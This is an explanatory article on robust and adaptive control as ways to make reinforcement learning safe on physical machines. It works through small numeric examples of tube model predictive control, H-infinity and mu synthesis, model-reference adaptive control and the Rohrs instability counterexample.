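# Robust control and adaptive control for safe reinforcement learning, and their limits with nonlinear and multi-agent dynamics

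## What do robust and adaptive control offer a system that learns by trial and error?

Robust control and adaptive control are two branches of control theory, the part of engineering that deals with steering physical systems such as aircraft, chemical plants and robots. Both are designed for systems that the engineer doesn't know exactly. In robust control, the engineer designs one fixed controller that works for every disturbance and modelling error within a stated bound. In adaptive control, the controller's parameters change while the system runs, in response to sensor measurements. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Its trials can wreck a real machine, so researchers have tried to combine it with robust or adaptive control.

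Adaptive control and RL developed separately. Adaptive control dates from the 1960s, when engineers built controllers that retuned themselves for fast aircraft and industrial plants. RL took shape from the 1980s on, around neural networks and theories of learning in the brain. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the remaining difference to where people in each field worked. RL researchers worked mostly in simulators, which permit millions of attempts, while control engineers worked on physical plants, where stability and safety come first and optimality is often not essential.

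### A shared vocabulary

The plant is the machine, or simulation of a machine, to be controlled. Its state is the set of numbers needed to predict what it will do next. For a legged robot, these include the angles and speeds of the joints and the tilt of the body. Control engineers call the rule that turns observations into actions a controller, and RL researchers call it a policy; the two words mean the same thing here. At each step the controller chooses an action, such as a motor torque. A disturbance is an outside influence that the controller does not choose, such as a gust of wind.

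With feedback, the controller's actions depend on sensor measurements. The controller and the plant then affect each other, forming a closed loop. Without feedback, in open loop, the controller follows a fixed sequence of actions whatever happens, so it can't correct for a gust that pushes the machine off course.

Control engineers usually write the next state as a definite function of the present state x and action u, plus a disturbance w:

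x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) + w(t)

In RL, the next state is drawn at random from a distribution that depends on the current state and action. A model with a bounded disturbance can describe the same machine, but it lends itself to analyzing the worst case rather than the average outcome, which is the usual focus with a probability distribution.

RL normally optimises an average. The designer assigns a reward, a single number, to every step, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. (Control engineers tend to minimise costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.) This objective doesn't forbid any particular state, so a fast walking policy that falls in one run out of a hundred may well score higher than a slower one that never falls.

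### Why trial and error is dangerous on a real machine

An RL algorithm typically starts with random actions. Later, it must still occasionally depart from the best behaviour it has found, or it would never find anything better. *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review by Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), points out that these exploratory actions may be unsafe. The algorithm cannot identify in advance which ones are.

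A robot can fall thousands of times while learning by trial and error. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard RL algorithm). It fell about 17,500 times on average over 16 million steps. A simulator can be reset after each fall, but a fall on hardware can destroy the robot.

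Real robots can have accidents other than falls. In the experiments of *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), an AI agent wrote programs for several robots and learned from the results. It turned one robot on the spot and swung the rear of its base into a cabinet. It also overloaded a wrist by lifting a bucket from a squat, and drove the elbow of a robot arm into a camera. The agent made a rule from each mistake. For instance, it made a rule to check the area that the base sweeps before every move, but only after the base had hit the cabinet.

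Some robots can withstand the wear of learning by trial and error. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) presents a 1.2-kilogram, four-legged robot designed for this. It learns to walk from scratch, on the hardware itself, in about an hour. Its 3D-printed legs are easy to replace, and its parts cost about $2,200 in all. A robot can therefore learn on hardware without any theory of safety if it is light, sturdy and cheap to repair and nobody stands in its way, but a car or a chemical reactor does not meet these conditions.

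An alternative is to train the policy entirely in simulation and put only the finished policy on the machine. This removes the danger of early random actions, but the policy then depends entirely on the simulator's accuracy. *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (2021) observes that policies trained in simulation often perform badly in real time because of errors in the model. If learning then continues on the machine to correct for these errors, the danger of trial and error returns.

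Daneshmand and colleagues note that no learning algorithm can guarantee safety at every step of training without prior knowledge of the dynamics; the most one can aim for is few failures. Brunke and colleagues likewise point out that a safety guarantee can only come from the assumptions and structure that the designer puts into the problem. Control theory offers a trial-and-error learner, first, a precise way to state such assumptions, and then proofs of what follows from them.

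### Stability, constraints and three levels of safety

Safety can mean either stability or constraint satisfaction. Stability means that after a disturbance, the state stays within a bounded distance of its target or returns to it. The usual way to prove stability is to find a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that decreases along every trajectory. Constraint satisfaction means that the state stays inside the safe set, which is the set of states where every safety constraint holds. For example, a car must stay in its lane, and a robot arm must stay clear of the people around it.

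Stability and constraint satisfaction do not imply each other. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the example of a stable robot that may pass through an obstacle on its way to the goal. A car that weaves from side to side forever without crossing a line satisfies its constraint but never settles. Brunke and colleagues list stability as one kind of safety constraint, but it is better to keep the two separate because much of classical control theory proves stability, while much of the demand from robotics is for constraint satisfaction.

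Brunke and colleagues write each constraint as a function c of state, action and disturbance that should not exceed zero, and distinguish three levels of how firmly the constraint must hold.

- **Level I, encouraged.** The designer adds a penalty for violations to the cost, or asks that the expected total of violations over a run stay below some threshold.
- **Level II, probabilistic.** At each step, c ≤ 0 holds with at least a chosen probability p.
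- **Level III, hard.** c ≤ 0 holds at every step, without exception.

The gap between the first level and the others is wide in practice. Daneshmand and colleagues also trained the simulated Go1 with constrained policy optimisation, an RL method with a limit on expected cost, which they set at 0.05 falls per episode. The rate settled at 0.96, and over the whole of training the robot fell more than twice as often as it did with plain PPO.

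The probability in Level II applies to a single step. If p is 0.999 and violations at different steps are independent, a run of 1,000 steps has only about a 37% chance of containing none. A hard constraint rules out violations at every step, but only in the cases that the designer allowed for. Real designs mix the levels. For example, a motor's torque limit is hard by nature, and a preference for the middle of the lane can be soft.

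### Robust and adaptive control side by side

Both methods start from an incomplete model. With parametric uncertainty, the form of the equations is known but some of the constants are not, as when a robot arm picks up a parcel of unknown weight. Unmodelled dynamics are behaviour that the equations leave out, such as the bending of an arm that the model treats as rigid.

| | Robust control | Adaptive control |
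|---|---|---|
| What the designer must know beforehand | A bound on the disturbances and on the error of the model | The form of the equations, though not the values of some constants in them |
| What changes during operation | Nothing in the controller | The controller's parameters, which follow the measurements |
| What the proof delivers | Stability, often with a stated level of performance, for every case within the bound | Signals that stay bounded and, under further conditions, an error that tends to zero |

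Robust control relies on a bound on the uncertainty, which the designer has to state. The bound may cover unknown constants, unmodelled dynamics and outside forces, but the proof does not apply outside it. With a generous bound, the controller gives up performance to guard against cases that never occur, which engineers call conservatism.

Adaptive control avoids some of the performance loss of robust control, because the controller adjusts to the actual plant instead of preparing for every plant it might have faced. Like RL, it improves a controller with data from the running system, but the designer settles more beforehand. An adaptive controller has a fixed structure with a few adjustable parameters, and the engineer derives the rule for adjusting them together with the proof of stability. An RL policy may be a neural network with very many parameters, trained with a reward that can express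 almost any goal. Adaptive control in its classical form holds a plant at a set point or makes it follow a reference, and does not discover new behaviors, such as galloping, on its own.

The adaptive column of the table leaves out two guarantees. First, the controller may not find the true constants. Vernade and colleagues state that the error can vanish while the parameters settle on wrong values. Second, a bounded state can still leave the safe set, for example by climbing to 50 before coming back. This second gap matters more for a learner on a real machine, and a very small example shows it.

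### One plant, two degrees of ignorance

Take a plant whose state is a single number x, with its target at 0:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

The number a is constant, but the controller is not given its value. The disturbance w takes a new value between −0.1 and 0.1 at each step. The safe set is |x| ≤ 1. For example, x could be a vehicle's offset in metres from the middle of its lane, with a kerb one metre away on either side. When a exceeds 1, an uncorrected offset grows. With a = 1.8 and no steering, an offset of 0.5 becomes about 0.9 after one step and about 1.6 after two.

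Suppose first that the engineer knows a to lie between 1.0 and 1.8. The fixed rule u = −1.4x turns the plant into

x(t+1) = (a − 1.4) x(t) + w(t)

The factor a − 1.4 lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so the new |x| is at most 0.4 times the old one plus 0.1. From 0.9, |x| falls to at most 0.46, then 0.28, then 0.21, and the bound settles at 0.1/(1 − 0.4), about 0.17. |x| serves as the Lyapunov function, since it shrinks at every step on which it exceeds that value. The constraint also holds, because from any state in the safe set the next |x| is at most 0.5. A single gain of 1.4, chosen in advance, therefore gives both stability and a hard guarantee. Not knowing a makes the bound slightly looser, since an engineer who knew a could cancel the term a x exactly and keep |x| within 0.1.

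Now suppose the engineer knows only that a lies between 0 and 2.4. A fixed rule u = −kx needs |a − k| < 1 for every possible a. If a is 0, k must be below 1; if a is 2.4, k must be above 1.4. No fixed linear gain does both, because the interval is too wide, not because a is too large. An a between 10.0 and 10.8 would be no harder to control than one between 1.0 and 1.8, given a motor strong enough to apply u = −10.4x.

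An adaptive controller can still stabilise this plant. After one step it has x(0), u(0) and x(1), and since w is at most 0.1 in size, a must lie within 0.1/|x(0)| of (x(1) − u(0))/x(0). For x(0) = 0.9, that interval is at most 0.22 wide. If the controller then uses the midpoint as its estimate of a, the estimate is off by at most 0.11, and the state settles within about 0.11 of the target. This is closer than the fixed rule's 0.17, even though the adaptive controller started with three times the uncertainty.

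The controller cannot guarantee |x| ≤ 1 after the first step. At x(0) = 0.9, the term a x(0) may be anything from 0 to 2.16. The best action is u = −1.08, which cancels the midpoint of this range and leaves an error of up to 1.08. The disturbance can add another 0.1, so the worst case is |x| = 1.18, and any other action has a larger worst case. If the worst does happen, with a = 2.4 and w = 0.1, the measurement fits no other value of a in the interval. The controller can then cancel the dynamics perfectly, but only after the state has violated the constraint.

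A better algorithm would not help. For this kind of plant, *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (Ho, 2026) computes the smallest worst-case peak that any controller can guarantee when it sees only the past, and proves that acting on the midpoint of the values still possible attains it. With the numbers above, that peak is 1.18 from a start at 0.9 and 0.22 from a start at the target. The hard guarantee is available from every start within 0.75 and no others. *Safe Learning* (Hönig, 2024), a set of lecture slides, similarly defines safety relative to a set of valid starting states. This set is smaller for a learner that has more to find out.

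In Ho's solution, the best controller never explores deliberately; it learns only from how the plant responds to disturbances. The controller can learn about a only when x is away from 0, so nudging the plant on purpose would let it learn earlier. But from rest, a nudge of 0.1 raises the worst-case peak from 0.22 to 0.34, because the unknown a amplifies the nudge before the controller can use what it has learned. This conclusion applies when success is measured by the worst-case peak. If the measure instead adds up penalties over time, deliberate probing can be part of the best policy.

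Finally, *a* must stay constant. If it could change arbitrarily between 0 and 2.4 at each step, no controller, adaptive or not, could guarantee any bound on the state, because measuring *a* at one step would give no information about its value at the next.

Nonlinearity and multiple agents complicate this picture in real plants. In a nonlinear plant, the response is not proportional to the state and the action, roughly as if the parameter *a* varied with *x*. In a multi-agent system, the behaviour of other controllers forms part of the plant or disturbance for each controller, and those other controllers act, and may learn, at the same time.

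## How does a fixed robust controller guarantee safety, and what does it cost?

Robust control grew out of optimal control's reliance on an exact model. By the 1970s, engineers with such a model could compute the best controller for a linear plant with random noise. This linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller minimises the average of a quadratic cost, which penalises squared error and squared action. Its Kalman filter estimates the state from noisy measurements, and a fixed gain turns the estimate into an action.

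Engineers describe a loop's tolerance of modelling errors by its margins. The gain margin is the range of ratios between the actuator's real and modelled strength over which the loop stays stable. In continuous time, if the controller measures the whole state directly and needs no filter, the optimal design keeps the loop stable with an actuator anywhere from half as strong as modelled to many times stronger. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that no margin is guaranteed once the filter is in the loop.

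The proof is an example with two state variables. The optimal design contains two numbers, f and d, where f grows with the penalty on errors and d with the assumed strength of the noise. The loop is unstable once the real actuator's gain is more than 1 + 1/(df) times the modelled gain. Penalizing errors more heavily or assuming stronger noise therefore shrinks the stability margin, which can become arbitrarily small.

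RL can have the same problem. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) took a discrete-time version of Doyle's example in which the optimal controller is stable only for actuator strengths between 0.9802 and 1.0007 times the modelled value, so an actuator 0.1% too strong makes it unstable. They searched for a policy by gradient ascent on the expected reward. The best policy they found had a control cost 8.3% above the optimum and was stable from 0.9633 to 1.0109. More training would not have helped, because policies with higher reward are closer to the fragile optimum.

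Adding noise during training does not help either. In this example, more process noise makes the margins smaller. Noise enters the loop from outside, whereas an error in the actuator's strength multiplies the controller's actions. When Venkataraman and Seiler multiplied the action by a random factor during training, the margins widened but the average cost rose. The design problem therefore needs to represent modelling error separately from noise, as robust control does.

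### The small-gain theorem

The gain of a system is the largest factor by which it can amplify the size of a signal. The size of a signal w, written ‖w‖, is here the square root of its energy, where the energy is the sum of w(t)² over all time steps. Two stable systems that feed each other form a stable loop if the product of their gains is below one. This is the small-gain theorem, which goes back to Zames (1966), *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*.

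To prove this, let an outside signal of size s enter a loop with gains g₁ and g₂, and let E be the size of the total signal at the point of entry. The total is the outside signal plus whatever comes back around the loop, so E ≤ s + g₁g₂E. If g₁g₂ < 1, then E ≤ s/(1 − g₁g₂). With gains of 2 and 0.4, for example, the total is at most five times the outside signal.

To apply the theorem to modelling error, the engineer redraws the closed loop as two blocks. The first contains the known parts, the model and the controller. The second, Δ, is the difference between the model and the real plant. If the known block has a gain of 2, the loop is stable for every stable Δ with a gain below 0.5. The engineer doesn't need to know anything else about Δ, which may be nonlinear or change over time.

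In the scalar example of the previous section, the rule u = −1.4x produces a loop with two parts: a one-step delay, which has gain 1, and a multiplication by a − 1.4. The theorem then requires |a − 1.4| < 1. Because the theorem allows Δ to vary, the fixed rule still works if a changes at every step to any value between 1.0 and 1.8.

The theorem uses only the size of the error, not its sign or timing. Consider x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + δx(t), where δ is a constant modelling error. The known part has a gain of 2, so the theorem guarantees stability for |δ| < 0.5. The loop is actually stable for every δ between −1.5 and 0.5, so the theorem's limit is exact for positive errors and far too strict for negative ones. If the designer knows only the error's size, however, the theorem is little stricter than necessary. *The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* proves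 that a modified form of the condition is both necessary and sufficient for stability under broad classes of nonlinear and time-varying errors.

### H-infinity control as a game

If the known block's gain sets the limit on tolerable error, the controller should make that gain small. For a linear closed loop G with disturbance w, the gain is the H-infinity norm:

‖G‖∞ = the largest value of ‖z‖/‖w‖ over all disturbances of finite energy

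Here z contains the quantities the designer wants to keep small, usually the error and the action. The LQG cost averages over random noise, while the H-infinity norm measures the effect of the worst disturbance. For the loop e(t+1) = 0.5e(t) + w(t), independent random pushes produce a typical error about 1.15 times the typical push. The worst disturbance is a steady push in one direction, which produces an error twice its size, so the H-infinity norm is 2.

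H-infinity control can be written as a game between the controller and an imagined opponent who chooses the disturbance. The controller minimises, and the opponent maximises,

J = Σ ( |z(t)|² − γ²|w(t)|² )

The first term is the error energy, and γ² is the price that the opponent pays per unit of disturbance energy. Starting from rest, the opponent can always get J = 0 by doing nothing. If the controller can keep J from rising above zero against every disturbance, then ‖z‖ ≤ γ‖w‖, which means that the H-infinity norm is at most γ. The engineer lowers γ until no controller can do this. As Keivan, Havens and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free μ Synthesis via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, recall, the best strategies of both players in the linear-quadratic game are fixed linear functions of the state. The solution is therefore an ordinary feedback gain, with no opponent present when the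 controller runs. (Nonlinear plants lose this simplicity.)

The one-state plant x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t) shows what the worst-case design gains and loses. Let z consist of x and u, and let the control rule be u = −kx. Minimizing the average of x² + u² gives k = 0.62, while solving the game for the smallest possible γ gives k = 1.

| | Best on average (k = 0.62) | Best in the worst case (k = 1) |
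|---|---|---|
| Average cost, for random noise of variance 1 | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| Largest ratio of the energy of z to that of w | 3.62 | 2.00 |
| Gain of modelling error below which stability is certain | 0.53 | 0.71 |

With k = 1, the state after each step equals the latest disturbance. Each disturbance then adds exactly twice its energy to the cost, once through the error and once through the action that corrects it, so the average and worst-case costs are equal for a given disturbance energy. This protection raises the average cost 24% above the optimum, even if the model is perfect and the noise is harmless.

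### Structured uncertainty and mu

A real model is usually wrong in several separate places. An aircraft model, for example, may have an uncertain mass, an uncertain actuator delay and a poorly known bending mode in the wing. The small-gain theorem treats these errors as one block, so it also covers impossible combinations, such as an error in the mass feeding directly into the bending mode. *Structured Uncertainty in Control System Design* (Doyle, 1985) instead represents the uncertainty as several distinct blocks, and its central tool is the structured singular value, μ (mu).

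At a given frequency, the known part of a linear loop acts as a matrix M, and the separate errors form a matrix Δ with one block for each error along its diagonal. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, define

μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest Δ with this structure for which det(I − MΔ) = 0)

When the determinant is zero, the loop can sustain a signal without any input, so it is at the edge of instability. The loop is stable for every structured error smaller than 1/μ, where μ is the largest value over all frequencies.

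For example, let M have rows (0, 10) and (0.1, 0). Its ordinary gain is 10, so the small-gain theorem permits errors only up to 0.1. If the errors are two separate numbers δ₁ and δ₂, the determinant is 1 − δ₁δ₂, which can reach zero only if at least one of them has size 1 or more. Hence μ = 1, and the loop tolerates errors ten times larger than the unstructured test allows.

Engineers can often find this out without computing μ. They rescale the signals between the blocks, as when switching from metres to centimetres, which changes the ordinary gain of M but not μ. In the example, a suitable rescaling turns the entries 10 and 0.1 both into 1, and the gain drops from 10 to 1. The smallest gain over all such rescalings is an upper bound on μ. To design a controller, engineers use DK-iteration, which alternates between finding the best controller for a fixed scaling and the best scaling for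 a fixed controller. When the model is known, each step is a convex problem, which computers solve reliably, but Keivan and colleagues note that the alternation may miss the best combination of controller and scaling.

Computing μ exactly is NP-hard, so there is almost certainly no algorithm that is fast on every large problem. Braatz, Young and colleagues proved this in *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation* (1994) for uncertain real constants, alone or together with unmodelled dynamics. They rewrote a quadratic optimisation problem already known to be intractable as a μ problem of similar size. *On the complexity of purely complex μ computation* (1998) extends the result to unmodelled dynamics alone.

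Approximating μ can be just as hard. Fu proved in *The Real Structured Singular Value is Hardly Approximable* (1997) that when the uncertain quantities are real constants, even deciding whether μ is zero is NP-hard. An upper bound within any guaranteed factor of μ, however large, would answer that question, so no polynomial-time algorithm can compute one unless P = NP. But when the only uncertainty is unmodelled dynamics, the rescaling bound is never off by more than a factor proportional to the size of the problem.

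These are worst-case results, and engineering problems have turned out to be much easier. ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, tested μ algorithms on 36 benchmarks, including aircraft, missiles and a hard disk drive. On the 29 with only real uncertain constants, the gap between the upper and lower bounds on μ averaged 0.95% after refinement, though refining them was sometimes very slow. The upper bound certifies safety. The lower bound comes with a specific set of errors that destabilises the loop, so it shows how much of the upper bound's caution is justified. ONERA also warns that many programs check μ only at selected frequencies, which makes the loop appear more robust than it is if they miss the critical one.

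### From bounded error to a safe tube

None of these tests deals directly with a hard constraint such as |x| ≤ 1. A wind that never stops has unlimited energy, so a bound on the ratio of energies doesn't limit the largest offset. To handle hard constraints, engineers use a robust invariant set. If the state starts in the set, no disturbance within the bound can push it out at the next step, so it stays in the set at every later step.

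If an error obeys e(t+1) = 0.5e(t) + w(t) with |w| ≤ 0.1, the interval from −r to r is invariant when 0.5r + 0.1 ≤ r, so r must be at least 0.2. An error that starts at zero can reach 0.1 after one step, 0.15 after two and 0.175 after three, but never exceeds 0.2.

Tube model predictive control builds a planner around such a set. Model predictive control uses a model to plan a short sequence of actions, applies only the first and then plans again. In the tube version described by Brunke and colleagues, the planner plans as if there were no disturbances but leaves room for them. The example here is again the plant x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with |w| ≤ 0.1 and the hard limits |x| ≤ 1 and |u| ≤ 0.5.

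1. **Separate the plan from the error.** The planned state p follows the model without disturbance, p(t+1) = p(t) + v(t), where v is the planned action. The error is e = x − p.
2. **Add feedback on the error.** The real action is u = v − 0.5(x − p). Subtracting the plan from the plant gives e(t+1) = 0.5e(t) + w(t).
3. **Compute the tube.** As above, the error stays within 0.2, so the real state stays in a band of that half-width around the plan.
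4. **Tighten the limits.** The plan must keep |p| ≤ 0.8 so that |x| never exceeds 1. The feedback may need up to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of the action, which leaves |v| ≤ 0.4 for the plan.
5. **Restrict where the plan ends.** Its last state must lie in a terminal set, from which a simple known controller can respect the tightened limits forever. Here the rule v = −0.5p does so from any |p| ≤ 0.8.
6. **Run the loop.** At each step the controller solves the planning problem, applies the first planned action plus the feedback correction, and repeats.

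The terminal set ensures that the planner always has a valid plan. At the next step, the planner can reuse the rest of the old plan and append one action from the simple controller. Without the terminal set, a car with a two-second planning horizon could choose a plan that ends at full speed just in front of a wall.

Stronger feedback narrows the tube. Raising the gain from 0.5 to 1 would halve it to 0.1 and let the plan go out to 0.9. However, the feedback loop would then become unstable if the motor were more than twice as strong as modelled, compared with four times at a gain of 0.5.

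### What a wide bound costs

In the scalar example with an unknown a, the fixed rule cancels the midpoint of the interval that must contain a. If the interval has half-width h, the rule guarantees that |x| settles within 0.1/(1 − h). This bound grows from the earlier 0.17 at h = 0.4 to 0.25 at h = 0.6, 0.5 at h = 0.8, and 1.0 at h = 0.9, where it covers the whole safe set. When h is between 0.9 and 1, the loop is still stable but the controller can no longer guarantee the constraint, and at h = 1 it can no longer guarantee stability either.

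This analysis is done before anyone knows the true a. If a lies at the midpoint, the real offset never exceeds 0.1, however wide the assumed interval was. A wide interval restricts the vehicle when a planner has to rely on the guarantee. A common simplification is to treat the modelling error as an extra disturbance. With |x| ≤ 1 and h = 0.4, the total disturbance is at most 0.4 + 0.1, so the tube has a half-width of 0.5 and the vehicle may plan offsets of up to half a metre. With h = 0.9, the tube takes up the whole lane, and the only permitted plan is to stay exactly in the middle. The vehicle then could not pull out around a parked bicycle, even if its true dynamics made this safe. Brunke and colleagues note that guarding against the worst case usually makes a robust controller perform poorly.

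### When the bound is wrong

Suppose the tube controller is following a plan at 0.8 with an error of 0.2, and a gust of 0.3 exceeds the assumed maximum of 0.1. The error rises to 0.4 and the state to 1.2, outside the safe set. If the wind then returns to its assumed range, the error falls to at most 0.3, then 0.25, and back towards 0.2. If the wind stays at 0.3, the error climbs towards 0.6. The hard guarantee is lost in both cases, but this loop remains stable and the error grows only in proportion to the disturbance.

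If the plant is unstable and its motor is limited, one large enough gust can push it too far for the motor ever to bring it back. With a = 1.8 and |u| ≤ 1.4, an offset beyond 1.75 grows at every step even at full power. Too large a modelling error can make the offset grow even without a gust. If a is really 2.5 and the controller uses u = −1.4x, every offset grows by 10% per step.

The bound must therefore come from a trustworthy source, often physical knowledge such as a manufacturer's tolerances or the strongest wind in which the machine may operate. Engineers can also measure how far the plant departs from the model, but their tests may miss the largest possible departure. Estimates of gain have a similar bias. Keivan and colleagues estimate the H-infinity norm from simulated inputs and outputs, and note that the estimate is typically below the true norm, which overstates the robustness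 of the loop. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2019) describes an experiment to estimate, without a model, how much delay a loop can withstand. For a nonlinear plant, such a margin holds only near the operating point where it was measured.

Statistical methods attach a probability to the bound. *Sample Complexity of the Robust LQG Regulator with Coprime Factors Uncertainty* (2021) combines a model learned from T steps of data with a robust controller that allows for the model's remaining error. The controller stabilises the true plant with high probability, and the theoretical bound shrinks roughly as 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as much data. Other designs in Brunke and colleagues' review use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an error estimate with each prediction, and often set the bound at two standard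 deviations. More data narrows the bound and makes the controller less conservative. But two standard deviations cover only about 95% of a normal distribution, so the guarantee is probabilistic rather than hard.

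## How does an adaptive controller adjust itself, and when does it fail?

In the 1950s, aircraft designers wanted controllers that could adjust themselves, because one fixed gain rarely suits a whole flight. A tail surface that barely moves an aircraft in thin air can turn it violently in dense air. The MIT rule of 1958 was an early general method. It uses a reference model, which simulates how the engineer would like the real system to respond to commands. The rule moves each controller parameter in the direction that reduces the squared difference between the model's output and the real system's.

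*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes how the MIT rule can make the loop unstable, especially when the parameters react late to the error. From the 1960s, researchers instead chose a Lyapunov function first and then derived an adjustment rule that makes it decrease. This approach is called model-reference adaptive control (MRAC).

### From a Lyapunov function to an update rule

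Take a plant with one state in continuous time, where dx/dt is the rate of change of x:

dx/dt = a x + b u

The engineer doesn't know a or b, only that b is positive, which means that a positive action pushes the state upwards. The reference model is

dx_m/dt = −c x_m + c r

where r is the command. The model's state settles at r, and the constant c, which the engineer chooses, sets how quickly it gets there. The controller is u = −k x + l r, with two adjustable gains, k and l.

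MRAC depends on a matching condition, which requires that some pair of ideal gains make the plant behave exactly like the model. Here the ideal gains are k* = (a + c)/b and l* = c/b. They exist whenever b is nonzero, but the engineer cannot compute them without knowing a and b.

Let e = x − x_m be the tracking error. Subtracting the model from the plant gives the error equation:

de/dt = −c e − b(k − k*) x + b(l − l*) r

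With ideal gains, the last two terms vanish and the error dies away at the rate c. To handle gains that are not ideal, the Lyapunov function includes the errors in the gains as well as the tracking error:

V = ½ e² + (b/2γ) [ (k − k*)² + (l − l*)² ]

The number γ is the adaptation rate, again the engineer's choice. The rate of change of V contains the term −c e², which is never positive, and several terms that contain the unknown gain errors. The following update rule makes the unknown terms cancel:

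dk/dt = γ x e  and  dl/dt = −γ r e

This leaves dV/dt = −c e². The rule uses only measurable signals, because a, b, k* and l* have dropped out of it. Since V never increases, the tracking error and both gains stay bounded. V also cannot fall below zero, so the integral of the squared error over all time is at most V(0)/c, where V(0) is the starting value of V. A short further argument shows that e tends to zero.

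Vernade and colleagues derive a version for plants with many states, in which each gain still changes in proportion to the signal it multiplies and to a weighted tracking error. With many states, the matching condition becomes restrictive, because the action must enter the same equations as the unknown terms. A motor in a robot's knee can cancel unknown friction in the knee, but not in an ankle that has no motor.

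Their demonstration simulates a joint with a natural frequency of 1. At time t = 50, its damping coefficient drops from 10 to 0.1, so friction that had strongly resisted its motion almost disappears. The reference model has a natural frequency of 10 and a damping coefficient of 1, which makes it fast and free of overshoot. The controller has one gain for the command, one for the joint's angle and one for its speed. To make the joint match the reference model, the ideal command and angle gains are 100 and −99 throughout, while the ideal speed gain jumps from 0 to −19.8. The controller has no advance information about the change, but its gains shift rapidly at t = 50 and the joint keeps tracking the reference accurately. However, these are ideal conditions, with no disturbance and a model of the right form.

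MRAC as derived here is direct adaptation, because the update changes the controller's gains directly. An indirect adaptive controller, such as the interval-midpoint controller for the one-step plant in the first section, estimates the plant's constants and then computes gains as if the estimates were true. Indirect adaptation lets the engineer use any design method that works for a known plant, and the estimates have a physical meaning that an operator can check. But a poor estimate can produce an absurd controller. In the example above, the computed gain k = (a + c)/b becomes enormous if the estimate of b passes close to zero.

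### Bounded errors can still be large

The Lyapunov argument does limit the early errors, but the limit contains the unknown gain errors, so the engineer cannot calculate it without further knowledge. A simple case shows how large the errors can become. Let b = 1 and let the command and the model's state both be zero, so that the controller only has to hold x at zero. The loop is then

dx/dt = (a − k) x  and  dk/dt = γ x²

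Along every trajectory, γx² + (k − a)² stays constant, so we can calculate the peak and the final gain exactly. Suppose a = 2, the vehicle starts half a metre from the middle of its lane with k = 0, and the kerb is again one metre away.

| Adaptation rate γ | Largest offset (metres) | Final gain k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.06 | 4.06 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 4.55 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 7.39 |

The offset tends to zero in all three cases, as the theorem guarantees. At the slowest adaptation rate, however, the vehicle first goes more than a metre past the kerb. The final gain depends on the starting offset and the adaptation rate as well as on the plant. If c = 1, the ideal gain is 3, but none of the runs ends at that value because adaptation stops once the error is gone.

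An engineer who knows that a is at most 2 can keep the offset within one metre by setting γ to at least 5.4. As in robust control, this requires a bound stated in advance, and it also requires a motor that responds instantly. The one-step plant had no such remedy, because a whole step passes before the controller can correct anything.

*Adaptive Robust Control Contraction Metrics* (2023) computes worst-case error bounds before the run starts for a wider class of nonlinear plants whose unknown constants lie in a known set. A planner can then leave room for the error, as in tube model predictive control. The paper's example has three states and four unknown constants, some of them in equations that the action does not enter directly, so the classical matching condition does not hold. A fixed controller designed for the midpoint of the set stayed within its bound but never brought the error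 to zero, whereas the adaptive version is designed to remove the error.

### Rohrs's counterexample

By the end of the 1970s, researchers had stability proofs for a family of adaptive controllers, but all of them assumed that the plant's equations had the right form. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) lists what the designer of a direct scheme must know in this ideal case: the plant's delay, upper limits on the order of its equations, and the sign of the action's first effect. Real machines also have unmodeled fast dynamics, such as actuator lag or frame vibration. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed that such dynamics can make the control loop unstable.

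In their well-known example, the controller's design assumes the first-order plant dy/dt = −y + 2u, with dy_m/dt = −3y_m + 3r as the reference model. In the notation of transfer functions, where s stands for differentiation, the assumed plant is 2/(s + 1). The real plant is

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The second factor acts like a fast actuator that passes slow commands unchanged and settles in well under half a second. Even with this factor, an ordinary fixed controller u = −k y keeps the loop stable for every k from 0 to about 17, well above the ideal feedback gain of 1.

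The trouble comes from the update rule, which multiplies the error by a measured signal and integrates the product. If both contain a sine wave of the same frequency, their product generally has a nonzero average, and the integral grows without limit. Rohrs and colleagues proved that this part of the loop has infinite gain, so the small-gain theorem cannot certify stability. The standard proofs instead required that the error's response never lag by more than 90 degrees, a quarter of a cycle. With the ideal gains, the real plant breaks this condition above about 4.7 radians per second. At 16.1 radians per second the lag reaches half a cycle, so a correction arrives with the wrong sign and reinforces the error.

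A command that contains a sine wave near that frequency can therefore make the loop unstable, and so can even a small disturbance. Suppose the command is zero, the controller has a single gain with the update dk/dt = y², and the sensor adds a ripple of amplitude 0.1 at 16.1 radians per second. Because y² is never negative, k can only rise. Feedback through the real plant multiplies the ripple by 1/(1 − k/17), so k rises faster as it grows. Starting from zero, k reaches the limit of 17 after roughly 19 minutes, and the loop becomes unstable. If the sensor had a constant offset of 0.1 instead, k would take about eight days to reach 17. The loop would stay stable under either fault if the gain were fixed at 1.

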